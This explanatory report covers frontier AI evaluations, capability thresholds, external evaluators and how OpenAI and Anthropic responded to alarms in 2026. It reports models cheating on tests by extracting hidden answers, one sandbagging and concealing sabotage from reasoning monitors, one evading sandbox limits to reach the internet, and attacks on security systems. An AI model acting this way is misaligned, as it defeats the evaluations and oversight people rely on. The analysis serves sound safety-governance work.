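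METR has since tried fewer, harder tests. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of arguments for the model to evaluate. A larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

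The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models still have room to improve on tasks like these, which test judgement that an AI researcher would need. But people have to grade some of the work, so running these tasks on every checkpoint costs more than running a coding test.

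### Models that cheat

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

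METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. But after METR found cheating, it was still unclear how to score it. The last column below compares METR's results with a hypothetical alert threshold of 24 hours.

| How to count cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Compared with a 24-hour alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
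| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, but the interval includes it |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but highly uncertain |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

Each way of scoring cheating biases the result. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may have just found a quicker way. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the usual rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the most generous one gave it a time horizon of nearly seven working weeks.

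The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for ranking models, because a developer shouldn't gain from a model that cheats. In tests for dangerous capabilities, however, the developer does gain, because the model appears less dangerous the more it cheats.

A threshold rule should say before the test what happens if the scoring method changes the result. A company could follow these steps:

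1. Calculate the score under every reasonable treatment of cheating, and publish them all.
2. Consider the danger ruled out only if even the highest result, including its margin of error, is below the alert threshold.
3. Otherwise, treat the alert threshold as reached and start the closer study that it calls for.
4. Fix the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. Use the new score if the model no longer cheats.

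Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would reach a 24-hour alert threshold. If every new model cheats on some tasks, every one may trigger an alert, so a company would want the repeated runs before taking a very costly step.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, which threshold tests are partly meant to detect. A company that relies on such evidence should make clear that the automated test was inconclusive.

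METR thinks that the prompts and exact wording of a task can also influence how much models cheat, and Metavert mentions cases in which agents lost marks for aiming at a score that their instructions told them to reach. Testers should therefore check that a model broke a clear rule before they record a run as cheating. If the cheating rate falls in the next model, they should also check whether that model cheats less or hides it better. Researchers have also found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes automated results in general less reliable.

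### Good scores and real work

A test can avoid all these faults and still be a poor measure of the danger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that, on real research tasks inside the company, agents succeeded on their own at an estimated 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If METR's curve fits these tasks, the two figures imply a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's suite.

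In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that test-based charts badly overstate what AI can do. METR had itself given some of the reasons, namely that its tasks are self-contained with clear criteria for success, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. But the comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the length of the tasks, and its staff may not give agents a typical selection of their work. Success also varied widely, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code, and on the shorter tasks it doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

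This is better evidence than a time horizon for a threshold about automating AI research, because it concerns the work the threshold describes. Not every test overstates danger, however. A company needs an agent to be reliable on whatever work comes up, but an attacker can choose the tasks that AI does well and may need to succeed only once.

#### The laboratory trial

Biology has the same gap between tests and reality. On a quick test, the model only has to answer a well-written question, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognise good advice and follow it by hand.

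A randomised trial tested whether AI helps novices do biology work in a physical laboratory. Of the 153 participants, some had help from AI models from mid-2025 and the others did not. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. In the same year, Claude Opus 4.5, which came out too late for the trial, scored more than twice the experts' average on virology questions with images. Scores like that fall well short of proving that novices could now do the laboratory work.

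But the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. The percentages fit four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so AI could have doubled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had.

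The trial's result is even weaker evidence about 2026 models. At a doubling time of four months, METR's measure of software ability grows 16-fold in 16 months. Nobody knows whether practical help with biology has improved at a similar rate, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. A developer can run the quick tests on both the trial's models and its own new one. If the scores are similar, the trial is still relevant. If the new model scores much higher, the trial can't rule out danger, though the higher score doesn't prove danger either.

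### A checklist for reading a system card

These questions matter most when a company concludes that its model is below a capability threshold. If the card doesn't answer one of them, the reader should treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

1. Which checkpoint did the company test, and how does the released version differ from it? If the scores come from several versions, look for the version behind each score.
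2. When did the company set the alert threshold? Check the previous card. If the threshold or the test has changed, look for a reason and for the old model's score on the new test.
3. How wide is the margin of error? To rule out danger, the upper end of the interval has to be below the threshold.
4. How did the last few models score? If they are all near the top, the test is saturated.
5. How hard are the hardest tasks? A suite of eight-hour tasks can't show that a model is unable to do a month's work.
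6. Has anyone audited the tasks that models fail? If a tenth of them are impossible, a score of 50% means the model solved about 56% of the rest.
7. Could the model have seen the answers? Private tasks, or tasks newer than the training data, are the best sign that it couldn't.
8. How many runs ended in cheating, refusal or a technical error, and how did the company count them? Recalculate the score with those runs as successes. If that takes it past the threshold, the company has not ruled out the danger with this test.
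9. How hard did the testers try to bring out the model's abilities? Look for the tools, the number of attempts and the limits on each, and whether the score was still rising at the highest limit.
10. Does any of the evidence involve real work or real people? Check which models it concerns, and how many people took part.
11. What did the outside evaluator actually test? METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policy, so its involvement alone doesn't confirm the company's conclusion.
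12. Which piece of evidence does the conclusion depend on? Set aside every test that failed one of the checks above and see whether what remains would still support it.

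## From an alarm to a decision

Heron-7's cyber score of 54% was two points above the alert threshold. The company does not know whether the model is dangerous, and its staff want to keep using it. A written procedure should already specify what happens next, who does it and how long they have.

### What should follow an alert

The invented company has set these limits for Heron-7:

| Step | Purpose | Who does it | Time limit |
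|---|---|---|---|
| Interim protection | Limit the harm if the alarm is real | Security staff | Same day |
| Confirming run | Find out whether a faulty test caused the score | Engineers | 2 days |
| Expert assessment | Judge whether the model can do what the capability threshold describes | Subject experts and red team | 2 weeks |
| Report | Set out the evidence, doubts and disagreements | Head of assessment, with a reviewer | 3 days |
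| Decision | Choose safeguards, further tests or a pause | A named executive | 2 days |

The company takes protective measures first because the other steps can take three weeks. It restricts who can use Heron-7, cuts off Heron-7's internet access and monitors its work. The company can undo these measures if the alarm proves false.

The company should use the confirming run to look for faults in the test, not to give the model a second chance to score low. With the earlier alert threshold of 52% on 100 tasks, the test misses a dangerous model 5% of the time. If the company acted only when a second run on 100 new tasks also raised the alarm, it would miss a dangerous model about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²). The false alarm rate for a harmless model with a true rate of 50% would fall from about a third to an eighth. But a false alarm at this stage takes only some expert time, so the company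 cancels the alert only if the second run reveals a fault, such as an answer the model could see.

The experts can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it has not, or that they can't rule it out. Their report should include any dissent, because the executive needs to know if one of three experts thinks the model is dangerous. If she orders more tests, she has to set a date for the results, and if she orders a pause, she has to state what evidence would end it. If she makes no decision in time, the company treats the threshold as crossed, because otherwise anyone who wanted to keep using the model would benefit from delay.

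### How three companies decide

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges a model's abilities from the Capabilities Report and its protections from the Safeguards Report. On safeguards, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or recommend stronger protections or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

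| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| After worrying test results | The Safety Advisory Group reviews them and may order expert assessment | Its experts assess the overall risk and draft a risk report | It estimates how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan |
| Who decides | The leadership, advised by the group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google, internally |
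| If doubt remains | The group judges all the evidence, and has treated models as High when it could not rule that out | Until February 2026, it treated the threshold as crossed; now it argues its case in the report | It may add protections, or revise the alert threshold if the model is far from the dangerous level |

OpenAI can also reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without those safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a risk report that relies heavily on a similar argument about competitors. At both companies, the outcome of an alarm can therefore depend on competitors' actions as well as on the model.

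OpenAI's framework also requires the company to start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Several of the decisions below were quick because the company had started preparing early.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards ready on the day

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold in its policy, though it had not confirmed a crossing. It applied the policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections from the day of release.

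Anthropic could act this quickly because it had planned the safeguards long before it needed them. In October 2024, it published a non-binding plan with four layers of protection against misuse. It would vet users who needed looser restrictions, screen requests and answers in real time, search for misuse afterwards with slower, more thorough monitoring, and respond rapidly when someone found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic also planned stronger security to stop people from stealing the model.

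On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed what that security had to achieve. Its ASL-3 standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version also dropped the requirement to protect against all other sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but insiders have the easiest access to a model's weights. Anyone checking whether a company applied the required safeguards should also check whether it recently changed the requirement.

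### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: ruling out becomes a matter of opinion

At the time, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. A model that crossed it would require an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

Anthropic relied heavily on its small staff surveys to conclude that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold, and it acknowledged that the evidence was weak. When it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not rely only on its judgement about the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

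Anthropic therefore did something close to what crossing the threshold would have required, while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. This was a sensible response to doubt, since writing a report is a small burden compared with the harm that a dangerous, unexamined model could do. But it is hard to reconcile with the decision on Opus 4, when Anthropic applied the biology safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. For Opus 4.6, it said it had ruled out the AI research threshold, even though it considered the evidence too subjective. A stricter reading of that evidence would have put Opus 4.6 in the same position as Opus 4.

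### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute about the consequence

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had decided, as a precaution, to treat the model as High. OpenAI decided quickly, but people soon disagreed about what the decision required.

The framework's safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity include protection against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI disagreed, saying the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

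Both readings have some support in the framework. The list of required safeguards has no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project. The risk described next to it is that a model with both abilities could get around OpenAI's own controls, which favours OpenAI. But OpenAI's reading made a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the framework treated as a research topic and OpenAI was still developing tests for. Cybersecurity was also the only category in which a High rating required safeguards against misalignment, as AI Lab Watch had noted in its review of the framework. If OpenAI's reading is right, a High rating alone would not require them in any category.

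OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the same document in which it applied the rule. A company should settle such questions before it knows which model they will affect, because otherwise it will be tempted to choose the reading that allows the release.

### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to a finding

Astra is the only one of these models whose developer concluded that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI reached its preliminary judgement the night before announcing it, and took another 25 days to reach its finding.

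| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face break-in, stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case |
| For two weeks after the break-in | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet its new security rules |
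| 18 August | Still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with a significant number of other workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

#### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an alert threshold for each biology test but no threshold for Critical in the cyber tests. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on its experts to judge whether Astra had reached that level. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it use up to 64 subagents, which work on parts of a task in parallel. The experts were allowed to supervise for safety and check the results, but not to suggest ideas or steer the work.

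Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours. It broke out of the hardened browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Experts have to check successes as well as failures, because the first browser result alone would have been weak evidence about a hardened target.

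Irregular's results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex had failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench seven months earlier, while Astra solved nine out of ten at least once. In tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's finding is reasonable given its own experts' results, but not all the evidence supported it.

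#### The rule that called for a halt

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But OpenAI slowed development rather than halting it, and continued training and tests that met the new security rules.

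Whether this broke the rule depends partly on when the rule took effect. If it applied only after a formal finding, it took effect on 1 September, the day OpenAI also announced that the safeguards were sufficient. On that reading, OpenAI did not need to halt, provided it had specified its standards by then. If being unable to rule out Critical was enough to trigger the rule, OpenAI should have stopped on 7 August. A separate passage in the framework supports OpenAI's approach, because it asks for additional safeguards during development for models that have reached or are forecast to reach Critical.

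Under the narrower reading, however, a company can keep developing a model while the finding is pending, and it controls how long the finding takes. OpenAI had good reasons to spend those weeks testing, including concern that Astra had seen the answers to an important benchmark. But a company that wanted to avoid a halt could delay classifying its model until the safeguards were ready.

It is harder to show that OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. In August it described stricter isolation, encryption of saved checkpoints and monitoring of all Astra's tool use. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI added that the safeguards had to prevent attacks by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. But the framework had only a High standard, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI was still working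 on a framework to codify its new practices.

OpenAI took the danger seriously and acted before it had proof. But it judged that Astra's safeguards met a Critical standard it had not published, so outsiders could not check the judgement.

#### Whether the safeguards were enough

OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer to release than its predecessor. In a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with the remaining 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone, but it does not estimate how often attackers succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts.

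OpenAI also limited most customers to a standard version that refuses more advanced cyber tasks, including writing sample attacks that prove a flaw is real, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work first.

To test whether the model itself would misbehave, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

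Tests of OpenAI's second line of defence, software that reads the model's written reasoning and stops suspicious work, also weakened the case. When testers told Astra to evade this monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes concealed sabotage. It was also less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI reported these findings in its safety overview and noted that most came from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. They don't show that Astra would do this unprompted. But the monitors are there in case training has failed to make the model trustworthy, and an untrustworthy model might try to evade them.

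#### What stopped work at OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's broadest pauses followed incidents rather than test scores. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but it later described the two-week training pause as a response to the break-in. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In response to the cyber alarm on 7 August, OpenAI had stopped only the Astra work that did not meet the new security rules.

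An incident is harder to dispute than a score, which may explain why it led to stronger action. But an alert threshold is meant to make a company act before anything goes wrong. A company could therefore write down which work it would stop after a serious incident, and stop the same work when a model reaches the alert threshold for the relevant ability.

The pauses delayed work, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved work to the new systems, to reduce the delay to that research. On 28 August it restarted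 the large run but still held back some smaller experiments.

#### What critics said

Reactions to the August pause were fairly favourable. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing development should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, though he expected more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He said the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify a model's alignment.

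Axios also pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Outsiders could see that two companies with similar models had reached different decisions, but they had no common rule for judging which was right.

California took a much harsher view of OpenAI in November, when it sued the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations concern OpenAI's conduct more broadly, not only its decision on Astra.

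### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests can neither show that a model is safe nor prove that it is dangerous. Biology is the clearest example. Models pass most of the quick tests, but the laboratory trial with novices was too small to show what those scores mean.

A simple calculation shows how a test can lose its value. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its quick test has a pass mark that 98% of dangerous models reach, along with half of the harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

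(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.4%.

If it passes, the chance rises to

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

A failure is reassuring, but a pass leaves a lot of doubt about whether the model is dangerous. As models improve, more harmless ones pass. Once 98% of harmless models pass, the developer's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous stays at its initial 10% after a pass. A failure wouldn't change the estimate either, because dangerous and harmless models would fail equally often.

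Astra's biology results came close to this. Astra exceeded OpenAI's alert threshold on three of the four tests for High, two of which may be saturated. On one of the three, it scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but it had refused many questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, which gave an upper limit of 90% and triggered an alarm. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

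#### Treating doubt as danger

One response is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the developer can't rule that out. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer then has to show that its model is safe, which is fair because it has the model, the staff and the test results. It also has a reason to find better tests, since it can remove the safeguards only with stronger evidence.

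The rule works well when the safeguards impose a small burden compared with the harm they prevent. In the earlier example, a low-burden response was worthwhile once the probability reached about 1%. A model that passes the quick test has a probability of 18%, far above that level. Even a saturated test, which leaves the probability at 10%, would justify keeping the protections. Every new model may then need them, but a company can treat monitoring and restricted access as a normal part of running powerful models.

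A halt, by contrast, made sense in that example only above a probability of about 33%, and the quick test can never raise the developer's estimate that high. Under a strict rule, the developer would have to stop work on every model it could not clear, including many harmless ones. Its leaders would then be under great pressure to declare, on poor evidence, that a model had not reached the threshold, so the rule might make their judgements less honest.

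Anthropic also objected that a precaution based on doubt does little to persuade other companies or governments to act. A company can protect its own model because it isn't sure, but it will struggle to convince a competitor to stop for the same reason.

#### Dropping fixed consequences

The other response, adopted in Anthropic's current policy, is to argue the case in a risk report and choose safeguards that suit the evidence. This avoids a costly halt over a test that almost every model passes, and it lets the company respond to dangers it did not foresee when it set its thresholds.

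But it leaves the decision to people with an interest in the result, when that interest is greatest. Readers of Anthropic's 186-page report could dispute its reasoning that no pause was necessary, but they could not point to a test result that would have required one. In the Astra case, the halt rule did not produce a complete halt, but it gave OpenAI a reason to announce its doubts within a day of reaching them, and it gave outsiders a specific commitment to compare with what the company did.

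A company could keep fixed consequences and match them to the strength of the evidence. If it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it would automatically apply protections it can reverse, such as tighter security, monitoring and restricted access, and set a deadline for an expert finding. If the experts found that the model had crossed the threshold, or the deadline passed without an answer, the company would stop training until it had published a safeguard standard and shown that it met that standard. With a 30-day deadline, OpenAI would have finished its assessment of Astra in time, but it would have had to publish its Critical standard before continuing training after 1 September. The company would lose some freedom, but a high score alone would not halt training.

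This doesn't solve the problem of competitors who keep going. In a post on 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for shared standards.

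The proposed first limit concerns whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which OpenAI had found harder with Astra than with its predecessor. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to measure and gives every company the same kind of number, but a model could become much harder to monitor while predicting text only slightly better. The other evaluations would have to detect that danger, and developers would still need to agree on what to do when the results were unclear.

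## Testing models built by others, and how often

OpenAI relied mostly on evidence from its own staff when it classified Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. Outside evaluators can check such judgements only with the developer's help, because most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. How much they can establish depends on what the developer lets them see, how long they have and what they may publish.

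### What an outside evaluator can see

| Access | What the evaluator can learn | What it still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the released model does for ordinary customers | Abilities that the safeguards block, and earlier versions |
| A version with few safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the protections | Whether the model was holding back |
| The model's raw written reasoning | Whether it planned to cheat or recognised the test | Anything it didn't write down |
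| Checkpoints and training records | When an ability or a bad habit appeared, and what the training rewarded | How staff use the model and respond to warnings |
| Staff, documents and internal systems | Whether the company's precautions work in practice | Whatever the company excludes, such as customer data |

For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the first three kinds of access. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning, as well as a guide to OpenAI's agent software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use.

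METR saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and found this partly reassuring because if OpenAI's monitoring caught these faults, it would probably catch worse ones too. A better-behaved successor would not have reassured METR in the same way, because it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought a test before release could not show whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, since finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

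OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, still considers the usual arrangement inadequate. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo adds that the risk often depends on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

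Government bodies do not automatically get more access than nonprofits do. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI depend largely on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, although they can consult their countries' security agencies about real attacks. The EU AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents and, if those don't settle whether a company has complied, evaluate the model. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and the European Commission can fine a company that refuses. These powers are useful only if the office has people who can run the tests, and the experts behind the EU's code doubted that it did.

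### Who controls the findings

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

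METR had more control in an earlier pilot. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

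A company's right to redact an evaluator's report can still prevent readers from checking the reasoning. If the evaluator may publish "the risk is low" but not the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement if the evaluator is more independent. At a minimum, readers need to know whether the missing evidence was important, which METR disclosed for the pilot.

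### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports for over a year. The first was a pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts before assessing it in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also reviewed the unredacted sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

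METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

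METR mainly criticized the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It noted that its own earlier research had found people's answers to such surveys poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the 16-person sample, as a negative one. METR's broader objection was that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had missed in its argument.

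#### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had more time and access for its next assessment. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

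They based their main estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with the growth before then:

- The index had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

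METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

These figures are relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which depends partly on whether progress has doubled. The estimate is almost exactly two, and its interval includes values above and below two, so the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

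METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have discovered this from the public text. METR could disclose in its review whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the missing information was important to the findings.

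METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

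His second reason is serious, because a report meant to reduce the danger could increase it. But because of the redactions, METR is the only outside body that has seen the full case. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis without making anything public.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In a 12 September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", while OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

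Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports and would only redact confidential information.

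#### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

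Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR, the only evaluator at the highest level, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of the August risk report, is at the lowest level.

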